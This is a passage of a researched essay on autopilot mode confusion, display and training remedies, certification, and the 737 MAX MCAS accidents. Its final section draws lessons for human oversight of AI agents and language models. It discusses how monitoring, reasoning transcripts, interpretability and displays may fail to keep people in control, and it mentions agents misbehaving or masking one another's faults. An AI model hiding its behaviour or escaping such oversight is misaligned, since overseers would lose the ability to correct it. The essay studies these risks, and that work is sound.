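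Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots then flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle in one of three groups. One group used the existing annunciator with no extra training. The second used the same annunciator after up to two hours on a computer tutorial on vertical guidance the night before. The third took the tutorial and flew with the new annunciator. The researchers stopped the simulator eight times and asked what the aircraft was doing, what it would do next, and which targets it was following. The pilots also had to assemble the next annunciation from sliding strips of codes.

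| | No tutorial, old annunciator | Tutorial, old annunciator | Tutorial, new annunciator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hours on the MD-11 | 1,672 | 1,022 | 604 |
| Next annunciation assembled correctly | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Questions about the present situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Questions about the next situation | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Next altitude target only | 64% | 79% | 96% |

The pilots with the new annunciator assembled the next annunciation significantly better than both other groups, although they had the least experience on the aircraft. The tutorial alone made no statistically significant difference. Feary and colleagues saw a trend in its favour, but on questions about the next situation, pilots who had taken it scored slightly lower than those who had not.

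The test favoured the third group. The answer sheets used the new annunciator's names for manoeuvres, so the other pilots had to translate the codes first. They also had to choose two modes when assembling an annunciation, whereas the third group chose one. These advantages can't easily explain the result for the altitude target, which appeared as a number on both annunciators.

The experiment also doesn't show whether pilots would look at the new names unprompted, because the researchers prompted them with questions. The researchers also kept the flight in the fully automatic mode for as long as possible, although Feary and colleagues considered mixtures of automatic and pilot-selected modes more troublesome.

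Several pilots were uneasy that the new annunciator no longer showed whether pitch or thrust was holding the speed. The crew at San Francisco needed to know that neither was holding it. Feary and colleagues suggested restoring this information, which would make the display more complete but also bring back some of the codes they had tried to remove.

### Fewer modes, or better pictures of them

Hutchins proposed a larger change in *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, a screen that would replace the mode control panel and take over some of the annunciator's work. Each mode appeared as an icon, which the pilot touched to select it. Hutchins argued that people recognise a visible difference faster and more reliably than they work out the meaning of a text code. Both pilots could also point at the same picture when discussing what the automation would do. By contrast, existing aircraft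 mostly do not show the conditions a mode needs before it will engage.

Hutchins installed a working prototype in a NASA simulator. Dubus, Brock and Mackay report in *Integrating Rigorous Qualitative Methods into the Design and Evaluation of Safety-Critical Systems* that he evaluated the design with a cognitive walkthrough, in which analysts go through a task step by step and look for places where a user could go wrong. The walkthrough suggested that the design would prevent or reduce certain errors, but this is weaker evidence than a trial with pilots.

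Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw at Boeing redesigned the modes themselves. In the version that Rosenkrans describes, seven modes cover everything from taxiing to landing, compared with about 25 on a typical airliner. The annunciations describe the flight path, such as CLIMB or LEFT TURN, and show whether the target comes from the FMS or the panel. Approach, landing and go-around use the same modes as the rest of the flight, so a pilot would probably not need to remember a special way out of the approach mode, something most pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment could not fully describe.

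Seventeen pilots tried the Boeing design by performing tasks and answering questions about what the automation was doing. Mumaw writes in the abstract of his 2021 article that a handful of redesigns removed or reduced confusion and errors. He helped create one of them, so his judgment is informed but not independent.

The same article proposes an "interpreter" display as a fallback if manufacturers won't replace the existing interface. Airlines could add this screen to aircraft already in service. It shows, from above and from the side, what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Pilots have tested an early version for speed of response, workload, awareness and ease of use. The display would spare pilots some of the work of applying the mode rules in their heads, but it wouldn't change the modes or simplify the rules.

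Smaller changes have had mixed results. In a 2016 eye-tracking experiment that Dubus and colleagues review, researchers moved the annunciator from the main flight display to a place beside the mode control panel, where pilots make their selections. The move did not harm performance, and pilots who looked at the annunciator there were slightly faster. A touch screen for choosing targets and modes, tested in 2017, did worse. Measurements showed no significant improvement in awareness even after a major redesign, and pilots' answers to questions after the flight indicated lower awareness than with the conventional controls.

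### Why airliners kept the old displays

Mumaw's 2021 article attributes the lack of change to economics. Pilots qualify to fly a particular aircraft type, and a manufacturer can often sell a new version under the existing qualification if it is similar enough to the old one. Airlines then save on training and can assign the same crews to both versions. A new set of modes could put the shared qualification at risk. It would also risk delaying certification, because the regulator would have no experience of approving such a design.

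Even a manufacturer willing to take that risk would need decades to change what most pilots see. If airliners serve for 25 years and the total number stays constant, airlines replace 4% of the fleet each year, so a display fitted to every new aircraft reaches half the fleet after 12 or 13 years. The change takes longer if the display appears only on new types while factories continue to build the older ones. In a 2000 presentation, Mumaw told the industry that better designs would have to go onto aircraft already in production to affect safety.

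According to the 2013 working group, the low accident rate also made the costs of further safety changes very hard to justify. Avoiding one more accident is worth a great deal, but when accidents are rare, it is hard to prove that a particular display would have prevented one.

Some airlines chose to use fewer modes. Hutchins reported in the 1990s that many of Boeing's customers asked the company not to teach their crews VNAV, and that United Airlines did not teach it in its training centre. Southwest Airlines fitted metal covers over the VNAV and LNAV switches on its Boeing 737s. Covering the switches prevents confusion about those modes, but the airline loses the fuel savings and precise paths they provide. This has also become less practical. The 2013 working group expected future routes to depend more on the FMS, with some arrival procedures too complex and exact to fly by hand.

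### What the certification rules now require

The FAA and its European counterpart revised the rule for flight guidance systems, § 25.1329, in 2006. It was the first US amendment since 1964. The new version requires manufacturers to indicate modes and transitions, and to design the controls, indications and alerts to minimise errors and confusion about the system's behaviour. It also requires protection against unsafe speeds while the system is in use.

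The accompanying guidance, as Rosenkrans summarises it, warns manufacturers about specific problems that had already led to pilot errors, such as speed and heading knobs that feel alike, single switches that select different kinds of target, and switches that move so easily that pilots change mode by accident. It recommends telling pilots clearly when the system is protecting the speed for a sustained period. Some situations may also need a sound, for example when the autopilot is nearing the limit of what it can control. This principle, which specialists call "bark before bite", lets the pilot take over before the autopilot disconnects by itself.

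The guidance suggests showing a box or a flashing code for about ten seconds when an armed mode engages. This was already common practice. Boeing's aircraft boxed each new code, but pilots in the 747-400 study often did not look at it, so there was already reason to doubt that the practice was enough.

A second rule, § 25.1302, which the FAA adopted in 2013, covers all the equipment that crews use in flight. It comes closest to meeting the 1996 team's recommendation that regulators examine new designs for features that lead crews into error. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" where it matters to the crew's task, and the crew must be able to intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help crews manage errors reasonably expected in service.

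This wording addresses mode confusion much more directly than a requirement for an indicator light. It is also harder to check and leaves more room for judgment, because whether behaviour is predictable depends on what a pilot knows and expects. Even with model checking, a manufacturer and a regulator would have to agree on what pilots believe.

Both rules apply mainly to new designs, so they left most of the existing fleet unchanged. The Boeing 777, the type that crashed at San Francisco, entered service in 1995.

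### Calling out modes and learning how they work

Airlines could change procedures and training much faster than manufacturers could change aircraft. The most common new procedure was the mode callout, which costs little and gives the second pilot a chance to object. However, crews in the 2006 eye-tracking study usually made the callout before looking at the annunciator. Some airlines rejected callouts as too burdensome and possibly distracting.

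A better remedy may be to teach pilots how the modes work. Mumaw told the same audience in 2000 that airlines were mostly teaching pilots how to operate the automation, when they also needed to know why a mode exists and when to use it. Boeing wanted to give them a "simple but complete" mental model. Its plan linked three kinds of explanation:

- Descriptions of tasks, such as starting a descent early, with the choices and traps involved.
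- Descriptions of modes, such as flight level change, covering what each mode is for, how it works and how it can mislead.
- Descriptions of broader concepts, such as the descent path that VNAV calculates.

A pilot would be given a problem in a desktop simulation, choose a mode, see the result and then discuss the principle behind it. Boeing began with the 757 and 767 and planned to test whether the material improved performance. It left the airlines to create the training courses.

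In a NASA study, *Teaching Cockpit Automation in the Classroom*, Casner (2003) tested such teaching on eight flight instructors who flew small piston aircraft. They attended six three-hour classes, with a textbook and an overhead projector but no simulator. The classes covered how the FMS turns a route into targets, which modes are used to reach each target, and what the aircraft would do if the crew did nothing more.

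Each pilot then had one practice flight in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, followed by a test flight between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Casner sat in the other seat and marked a task as failed if the pilot needed any help, even a gesture.

| Part of the test flight | Average score |
|---|---|
| Carrying out controllers' instructions | 76% |
| Naming the modes and targets in use | 96% |
| Saying what the aircraft would do with no further input | 81% |
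| Explaining how a function works | 88% |
| Knowing the aircraft's position | 90% |

These are striking results for people who normally flew light aircraft. Like the airline pilots in the other studies, they found it harder to predict the aircraft's behaviour than to name the modes. But the study had no comparison group, and the pilots had received a list of the knowledge and skills the test would cover. Casner also tested them soon after the course, so the study can't show how much they would remember after a year of routine flights, when Javaux would expect the rarer rules to fade.

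An earlier Casner study did include a comparison group. Pilots who had learned to use automation in small aircraft completed 75% of the manoeuvres in a regional jet simulator, compared with 25% for pilots without that training. Both studies tested beginners. The MD-11 tutorial, which had little measurable effect, was for pilots who already knew the aircraft, lasted about two hours and had too few participants to detect a modest benefit. Basic teaching therefore seems to help people learn an unfamiliar system, but there is less evidence that a short course can fill gaps in experienced pilots' knowledge.

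Training pilots where to look may be less promising. The NASA study of 737 first officers included an hour of monitoring training. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues analyse the pilots' eye movements and question whether instructors can identify and teach a set pattern.

### The 2013 review

The most thorough review of these remedies came from PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers. Its task was to update the 1996 report. The covering letter counts 29 findings, though the summary numbers only 28, and there are 18 recommendations. An appendix goes through the earlier report's recommendations one by one:

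| Recommendation in 1996 | Status in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Update the autopilot rule | Completed |
| Evaluate new designs for features that lead crews into error | New rule published |
| Teach pilots about mode and speed hazards | Model training programme written, "not a complete solution" |
| Standardise mode names, selectors and displays | Not really addressed for airliners |
| Change air traffic procedures that don't suit automated aircraft | Attempted, not completely successful |

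The authorities had thus made more progress on changes they could make by writing a rule than on changes that needed manufacturers to agree on a common design or controllers to work differently.

The group described the measures against mode confusion as "only partially successful". Mode selection errors featured in 27% of the accidents it reviewed, but it did not review all accidents, and some of these errors may have been simple slips. Airlines also told the group that indirect mode changes were common, and gave the switch from VNAV PTH to VNAV SPD as an example. Eight years later, Brazilian pilots named the same change as confusing.

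The group's evidence about callouts came from observers who rode on the flight deck during normal flights and rated the crews. Problems with modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings for the use of automation. Crews who correctly announced, checked and confirmed their modes still sometimes became confused. Other crews avoided confusion by anticipating what the modes would do, and they briefed each other in more detail than the procedures required. During descents and landings, observers mentioned knowledge in over a quarter of the outstanding ratings, nearly always when describing a problem the crew had avoided.

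These ratings do not prove that knowledge prevented the problems, because an observer who sees a flight go well may credit the crew with understanding it. But they are consistent with the 747-400 study, in which looking at the code VNAV ALT was not enough. They also suggest how a callout rule can do harm. Several airlines told the group that they had focused too much on announcing modes and too little on where the aircraft was going.

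Training had not solved the problem either. In a 2011 Boeing survey of airline pilots that the group cites, 61% reported several difficulties completing tasks with the FMS during their first six months on their current type. Only 25% said their training had prepared them adequately, and 42% had learned to use the FMS in practice while flying for the airline. In the 1990s, Woods and Sarter had criticised the same reliance on learning "on the line".

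The group's main recommendation on modes was that airlines should improve training and procedures in the near term, and that manufacturers should later reduce the number and complexity of modes as pilots see them and improve the feedback about mode changes. Researchers had been giving much the same advice on design for two decades. Eight years after the review, Mumaw found that mode confusion was still contributing to accidents and incidents.

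### Separating one remedy from another

This record does not establish how much each measure helped. The 1996 team collected examples of mode problems but did not measure how often they happened per flight, so the 2013 group had no earlier rate to compare with its own. Airlines also introduced callouts and new training alongside many other safety measures, so the falling accident rate does not show how much either contributed.

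The 2013 review also came too early to judge § 25.1302 or recent training such as NASA's 2025 monitoring tutorial. Mohrmann argued in 2026 that crews' difficulties with opaque systems still limit safety. This suggests that the problem has not gone away, but Mohrmann did not test any of the remedies.

Airlines now record far more data from ordinary flights than they did in 1996, so they could test changes better. An airline could introduce a changed display or training course to half of its fleet or pilots first, then compare how often aircraft in each group miss an altitude or lose speed in the modes concerned. These events are common enough to count, unlike crashes. The two groups would need to fly similar routes, and the test would miss any confusion that did not affect the flight path. It would still measure the effect of one change at a time, which the industry's reviews have not been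 able to do.

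## Did pilots keep authority over systems they did not fully understand?

Pilots mostly kept authority over these systems. When the automation surprised them, they could nearly always switch it off, choose a simpler mode or fly by hand, often without first working out what had gone wrong. These options did not help when a crew did not notice that anything was wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the usual ways of taking over were also not enough to counter a system that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals.

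US regulations make the captain "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. The captain is therefore responsible for the flight but may not be able to control it. Practical authority is a pilot's ability to foresee, notice, stop and redirect what the automation does. On the flight deck, it rested on the pilot's understanding of the automation, override (the ability to disconnect the automation and fly by hand), and verification. In verification, engineers and regulators check beforehand that a system behaves as specified within a limited task and that dangerous failures are rare.

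### What certification counts on

Regulators have long relied on override and verification when they approve an autopilot. The Indonesian investigators of the first MAX accident describe the FAA's test for malfunctions in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019):

1. The autopilot misbehaves, and the test pilot recognises this, normally no sooner than one second later.
2. In a climb, cruise or descent, the test pilot waits at least three more seconds before reacting.
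3. The test pilot then recovers by hand, without a dangerous manoeuvre and without needing more than 75 pounds of force on the controls for a short time, or 10 pounds for longer.

An aircraft can pass this test even if the pilot has no idea why the autopilot misbehaved.

Verification also covers how often a failure may happen. The more serious engineers judge a failure to be, the rarer it has to be. A "major" failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million. But the seriousness of a failure often depends on how the crew responds. KNKT points out that the probability calculation leaves out human error, even though designers often count on the crew to contain a failure. If the crew doesn't respond as the engineers assumed, the verification is wrong.

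Since 2013, certification has addressed pilots' understanding to some extent through § 25.1302, which requires systems to behave predictably and unambiguously, but the rule did little for the 737 MAX. Christopher Hart chaired a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities that reviewed the aircraft's certification. Its report, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not identified the system at the centre of both accidents as one that had to comply with § 25.1302, and that nobody had designed human-factors tests for it.

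### Who could read the logic

Pilots had manuals that simplified the engineers' specification. Some simplification is necessary, and US rules partly require it. Manufacturers must leave out of the approved flight manual any information that is not directly related to airworthiness or not under the crew's control. This rule makes sense for the internal workings of a pump, but it is harder to apply to software that moves the aircraft without a command from the crew.

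Boeing pilots also use a second, fuller book, the crew operating manual. JATR found that FAA guidance had allowed Boeing to put most operating procedures there, although the FAA does not approve that manual. Boeing could therefore change those procedures without certification oversight.

The regulators did not have full information about the new system either. Many of the MAX's certification documents were revisions of documents for the previous 737, and the description of the system was spread across several files. The panel concluded that the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from these documents which sensors the system used or how far it could move the tail. In principle someone could have worked out what the system would do, but few people outside Boeing had all the information needed.

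### A system the crews had not been told about

The system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. Without MCAS, the control column would have become lighter to pull as the aircraft neared a stall, which the certification rules do not allow. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down.

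MCAS was not an autopilot mode. It worked only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, so disconnecting the autopilot did not remove it. Like the mode logic, it followed fixed rules:

- It used the reading of one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two.
- If that reading was too high, it moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed.
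- If the pilot used the electric trim switches on the control column, MCAS stopped and reset. Five seconds later it could start again.

A full movement of 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds at 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing expected the crew to react within four seconds, by which time the stabilizer would have moved only about 1.1 degrees. The full nose-down range was 4.2 degrees, so two full uncorrected movements were enough to reach its limit.

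After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but its simulator tests of an unwanted activation had gone only as far as 0.6 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would correct the trim fully each time.

From March 2016, Boeing proposed removing MCAS from the crew manual and from the list of differences that pilots moving to the MAX had to learn. It argued that MCAS worked in the background, that crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation, and that they could handle a fault with existing procedures. The FAA accepted this. According to KNKT, the discussions did not cover the kind of failure that later occurred.

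### Two flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, engineers at Denpasar fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. It read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the control column began to shake at take-off to warn of a stall, although the aircraft was flying normally. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, in the observer's seat, warned that the aircraft was diving. After MCAS had activated 12 times over 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain moved two switches that cut off the stabilizer's electric motor, and the crew trimmed the aircraft with a hand-turned wheel for the rest of the flight.

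These pilots had never heard of MCAS, but they regained control by treating the problem as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency that pilots of earlier 737s trained for. The captain's written report, however, did not mention the shaking column, the stabilizer or the switches. As a result, the crew that flew the aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning had no description of MCAS and no account of how their colleagues had dealt with it.

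The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The flight shows how far the assumptions about override were from what pilots did:

| What Boeing assumed | What happened on the accident flight |
|---|---|
| The crew would react within seconds | The captain pulled the column back in under two seconds, but first used the trim switches after about ten |
| The crew would correct the trim fully each time | The captain largely did, but after one movement of 2.0 units the first officer restored only 0.2 |
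| The crew could hold the nose up with the column | The force on the column reached 103 pounds |
| The crew would recall the runaway-stabilizer procedure if needed | They never began it |

The captain had kept control by repeatedly trimming the nose up, but he did not tell the first officer this when he handed over. The first officer's short presses made things worse because each one reset MCAS without undoing its nose-down trim. KNKT lists three ways the crew could have recovered: trim fully each time, use the cutout switches, or stop using the trim switches altogether, which would have stopped MCAS from resetting. A pilot would be unlikely to think of the last one without knowing that using the trim switches reset MCAS.

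Pulling the column back, an instinctive response, normally interrupts electric nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing had disabled this while MCAS was operating. The stabilizer also stopped and started, so the fault did not look like a typical runaway. The stall warning may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel. A message that the two sensors disagreed would have helped, but a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional display.

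The sensor was fairly reliable. Boeing counted 25 false or early stall warnings of this type, mostly from angle-of-attack faults, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. That is about one per 10 million hours, roughly the maximum rate allowed for a hazardous failure. KNKT estimated one failure per million hours for the MAX, but based this on a single event. Using one sensor was therefore acceptable only if crews could cope when it failed. Boeing assumed they would, so it classed the failure as major rather than hazardous.

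### When the crew had been told what to do

In November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add runaway-stabilizer instructions to the Boeing 737 MAX flight manual. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX with a false sensor reading crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

This crew did use the cutout switches. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim and flying fast, and the pilots could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They then appear to have restored the electric power, which let MCAS act again. JATR explains that the force needed to turn the wheel rises with both speed and mistrim. An override that works in the first seconds can therefore be unusable a minute later. The training syllabus did not specifically cover this increase in force, and the Boeing engineering simulator that the panel used did not reproduce the wheel's resistance.

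Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* records that the Ethiopian report attributed the crash to MCAS's repeated nose-down commands. The NTSB also blamed MCAS, but proposed adding the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and management of thrust to the probable cause, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The two explanations are compatible, since high thrust increased the speed, which made the manual trim wheel harder to turn. John Lauber, a former NTSB member quoted in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, argued that the investigators should have explored why the crew did not act effectively.

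### Misunderstood rules and undisclosed ones

At San Francisco, the pilots misunderstood an autothrottle rule that Boeing had documented, though inadequately. An airline could have taught it better, and a curious pilot could have asked about it. A Lion Air pilot could not have known to ask about MCAS, because nothing in the manuals or training pointed to it. Better displays and training can help pilots understand a rule only if the manufacturer includes it in them.

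Disclosure alone would not have been enough, though. The crew on the flight to Jakarta managed without it, and the Ethiopian crew crashed after the FAA had told pilots how to respond. Pilots do not always follow such instructions. JATR reports that after a 2005 accident in which a crew lost cabin pressure, the FAA required 737 pilots to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning horn sounded. When the horn later went off with an FAA inspector on the flight deck, the crew did not put on their masks.

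KNKT more modestly claims that knowing about MCAS would have improved the Lion Air crew's chances. That seems right, since the crew spent several minutes looking for a cause, and a pilot who knew of MCAS would have had one more possible cause to consider.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot push through

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether the pilot or the computers should have final authority near the edge of safe flight. On Airbus aircraft with electronic flight controls, the computers normally keep pitch, bank and angle of attack within fixed limits, however far the pilot moves the stick. Airbus calls this Normal Law. On Boeing's equivalent aircraft, such as the 777, the controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go beyond it.

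The Airbus approach lets a pilot who is about to hit a mountain pull back fully without fear of stalling, but it depends on good sensor data and on the designers having chosen limits that suit every emergency. Boeing's approach gives pilots more freedom to handle an emergency nobody foresaw, but also to make mistakes. Neither company's record fully matches its philosophy. On one Boeing model, for example, pulling back on the control column stopped interrupting the automatic trim.

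Airbus pilots also lose some of the computers' limits on their controls when the sensors fail. In 2009, ice blocked the speed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to Alternate Law, which lacks the normal stall protection. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), the angle of attack reached 41 degrees, so high that the computers rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid and the warning sounded again. The aircraft hit the sea about four minutes after the probes froze, killing all 228 people. The pilots had more direct control than on a normal flight, but they did not know what the aircraft was doing.

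### What pilots ask for, and what they are blamed for

In *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), the pilots' federation IFALPA argues that pilots should always know the status of any system that can move the control surfaces or change the thrust, whether or not the autopilot is on. They should also be able to undo an automatic change immediately, and to disengage a faulty system completely without "exceptional skill, alertness, or strength". The original MCAS would have failed nearly all of these requirements.

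The paper states what pilots want, and it comes from an organisation with a professional interest in their authority. Some of the organisation's demands are hard to reconcile. It wants pilots to know a system's architecture well enough to avoid surprises, but it also wants training not to be burdensome. The 737's vertical modes follow so many rules that pilots could have both the knowledge and the light training only if manufacturers simplified the systems. Taken strictly, the demand for "full control when desired" would also rule out Airbus's fixed limits, although the paper does not say so.

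A pilot who has legal authority but little control may still take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator absorbs blame to protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs impact to protect the driver. The Air France accident is one of her main examples. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, though the official report also discussed the equipment, training and feedback. Elish argues that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so only the pilot can have failed.

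Her evidence is mainly press coverage of a few accidents, and she does not examine legal liability. The FAA guidance she cites for this point applies to small aircraft, though the test for airliners is structured similarly. She also accepts that operators do not always take the blame. After the MAX accidents, much of the blame went to Boeing, and the Ethiopian investigators left out the NTSB's comments on the crew.

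The idea may describe certification better than it describes newspapers. Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to contain an MCAS fault within seconds, but Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. It had made them responsible for the outcome before either aircraft took off. Lauber's objection still matters, because an investigator who doesn't discuss the crew for fear of blaming them may miss why override failed.

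### Override needs something to trigger it

The record of routine flying suggests that pilots kept authority mostly by checking what the automation was doing and overriding it when necessary. Many experienced pilots could not explain common surprises, yet few of the surprises in the Dutch survey put the aircraft in an undesired state. If safety had depended mainly on understanding, pilots with such gaps should have been in trouble far more often. Checking kept most surprises mild, and pilots could usually correct the aircraft when they disliked what it was doing.

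However, the ability to override automation does not help a crew that sees no need to use it. The pilots at Strasbourg could have stopped the descent with a single movement, and those at San Francisco only had to push the thrust levers forward sooner. Newer aircraft may make the need harder to see. African Pilot (2026) reports on an IFALPA paper about trim systems, which describes crews who did not realise their aircraft was far out of trim until the situation had escalated. Electronic flight controls had hidden the change.

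The certification test assumes that pilots notice a fault quickly, but the evidence for this is poor. JATR found no studies to support the FAA's reaction times. The three-second figure dates to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In FAA studies, general aviation pilots sometimes took many minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction. Airline pilots in a NASA study also took much longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event.

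The objection limits the case for override but does not defeat it, because a pilot can notice that the aircraft is too low or too slow without knowing which mode is responsible. Noticing this helps less on approach, when there is little time to respond. The pilot also needs to know which system to disconnect, as the autothrottle's interference at Amsterdam showed.

JATR recommended that manufacturers remove hazards through design and so rely less on pilots overriding systems. Boeing's changes to MCAS follow this advice. Boeing said the system would now activate only if both sensors agreed, would respond only once to a false reading, and would never move the stabilizer further than a pilot could counter with the column. Boeing also updated the manuals and training, but if the design changes work, a crew should rarely meet an MCAS fault and could hold the nose up without knowing its cause.

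## What does the flight-deck record imply for human authority over AI?

The flight-deck record implies that being able to read a system is not enough to keep people in charge of it. Engineers could read all of an autopilot's mode logic, yet trained pilots still misjudged it. This matters for the common hope that people will keep control of artificial intelligence (AI) systems by learning to read them.

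The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. AI agents use these models to carry out tasks by running code and operating other software. Some researchers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Others work on interpretability, which means explaining the computation inside the model. The flight-deck record doesn't imply that either approach is useless, and in some respects people who oversee AI are better placed than pilots.

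### A warning from 1950

Dekker and Woods, two of the researchers who studied automation surprises, compare the flight deck with AI in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024). They begin with the mathematician Norbert Wiener (not the Earl Wiener who surveyed Boeing 757 crews), who warned in 1950 of "literal-minded" machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. When the two differ, such a machine takes an action that would be right in a different situation. Its information about the world is wrong, as the autothrottle's was at Amsterdam, whereas at Strasbourg the pilots probably had a wrong idea of what the machine would do.

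Dekker and Woods consider automation most dangerous when it is strong, silent and difficult to direct. It is strong if it has the authority to act without asking, and silent if it gives people little sign of what it is doing or will do next. MCAS was all three. They also criticise people who define "the automation" as the software alone, leaving out its sensors, alerts and controls. By that definition MCAS never failed, and they see the same mistake in discussions of AI. They want developers of any powerful automation to treat its misbehaviour as a top-level hazard from the start, rather than case by case as they do now.

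Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, extends the warning to AI agents. The talk draws on Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that one automated system can hide another's misbehaviour, or compensate for it until the crew can hardly recover the aircraft. Amsterdam fits this description, because the autopilot kept raising the nose to make up for the thrust the autothrottle had removed. Woods expects similar trouble when several AI agents and people share a task.

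Both works argue mainly by analogy. Dekker and Woods's cases involve conventional software, and the aviation findings in Woods's talk concern people flying aircraft. How far the analogy holds depends on the steps in the reasoning from the cockpit to AI.

### The argument, step by step

1. Autopilot mode logic is finite and fixed, and engineers can check all of it.
2. Airlines select the people who operate it, train them and test them regularly.
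3. Many of these people still cannot predict what it will do in less common situations.
4. An AI system that has learned its behaviour is far more complex, and most of its users have no training in it.
5. So being able to read an AI system will not by itself keep people in charge of it.

Engineers can search every combination of modes, though not everything that VNAV might do. Even specialists who had the whole specification made mistakes when they listed the ways into roll mode for Joshi and colleagues. That weakens the objection that pilots had only simplified manuals, and that perhaps nobody has tried giving operators a system they can understand.

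Pilots know their equipment far better than most people know the AI tools they use, but airlines mostly taught them how to operate the modes and left them to learn the rest from experience. The comparison with pilots is therefore closest for a programmer or office worker who supervises an AI agent alongside other work. It is weaker for researchers at an AI company, who may study one model for months with few other demands on their attention.

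Good evidence shows that pilots mispredict the automation in uncommon situations, such as the aborted takeoff that 16 of 20 pilots got wrong. But pilots can mispredict the automation without losing control, and nearly all surprises in airline service end harmlessly.

The step about complexity is the weakest. A colleague's brain is far more complex than an autopilot, yet people predict their colleagues well enough to work with them. The relevant measure is how much a person must know to predict the system for a given task. Heymann and Degani's driver, for example, needs to know only the current gear and the next one. A language model takes instructions in ordinary language, so a person who asks it to shorten a letter can foresee the result without learning 44 rules.

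An engineer can list every exception in an autopilot's mode rules that might surprise a pilot, but nobody can do this for a system that learned its behaviour from examples. An AI system might surprise people less often than VNAV does and still leave them less able to predict the next surprise. If Javaux is right that uneventful flights make pilots forget the exceptions, a long run of good results from an AI system would have the same effect on the people overseeing it.

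Autopilot mode logic is a clear counterexample to the idea that being able to read a system's logic guarantees control over it, and one counterexample is enough. The argument would hold even if AI systems were no more complex than autopilots. But a single counterexample can't show how much reading helps, only that people need something else as well. In aviation, pilots could also override the automation, and engineers had verified the equipment before it entered service.

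### Were the displays to blame?

Someone who hopes for readable AI can accept all this and blame the flight deck's displays. The logic was readable, but the annunciator showed pilots only abbreviations, and MD-11 pilots did better when Feary and colleagues gave them an annunciator that named the manoeuvre. On this view, the lesson for AI is to build better displays.

This objection is right about much of the record. It also implies that legibility in principle is not enough, because the operator needs the right information in a usable form. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction in its guidance on AI. An earlier issue of its concept paper had separate sections on explaining an AI system to its developers and to the people who use it in operation. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds that the level of explanation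 should suit the safety and operational context.

It is less clear that good explanations would be enough. In a talk, Woods described a study in which AI assistance helped or harmed people's performance depending on the problem's difficulty, and the AI's explanations did not improve joint performance. The slide gives neither the task nor the number of participants, so the result deserves less weight than the pilot experiments. But it is consistent with the 747-400 study, in which nine pilots looked at the code VNAV ALT and did nothing about it.

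People can also have the right information and set it aside. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of high-stakes decisions, distinguishes two kinds of over-reliance on a system. In weak automation bias, people follow the system without consulting readily available evidence against it. In strong automation bias, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. A clearer display could reduce the weak kind by putting the evidence in front of people, but it would do little about the strong kind, since those people already know about the evidence.

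A display for an AI system also has to leave out far more than the annunciator does. The annunciator can show every engaged mode because there are only a few at a time. A language model's internal state consists of long lists of numbers, and a single task can produce thousands of words of reasoning. A person or another program has to choose what the overseer sees, and a poor choice could hide a problem that the full record would reveal.

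Woods proposes displays that show people what the automation will do next. He calls them "What's Next" diagrams, and they resemble the interpreter display that Mumaw designed for airliners. A program can compute an autopilot's next mode from the rules and the aircraft's expected path, whereas an AI agent's next step depends on what it finds along the way, such as an error message or the contents of a file. The agent can present a plan, but the display would need to show changes to the plan just as clearly.

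### More time than a pilot has

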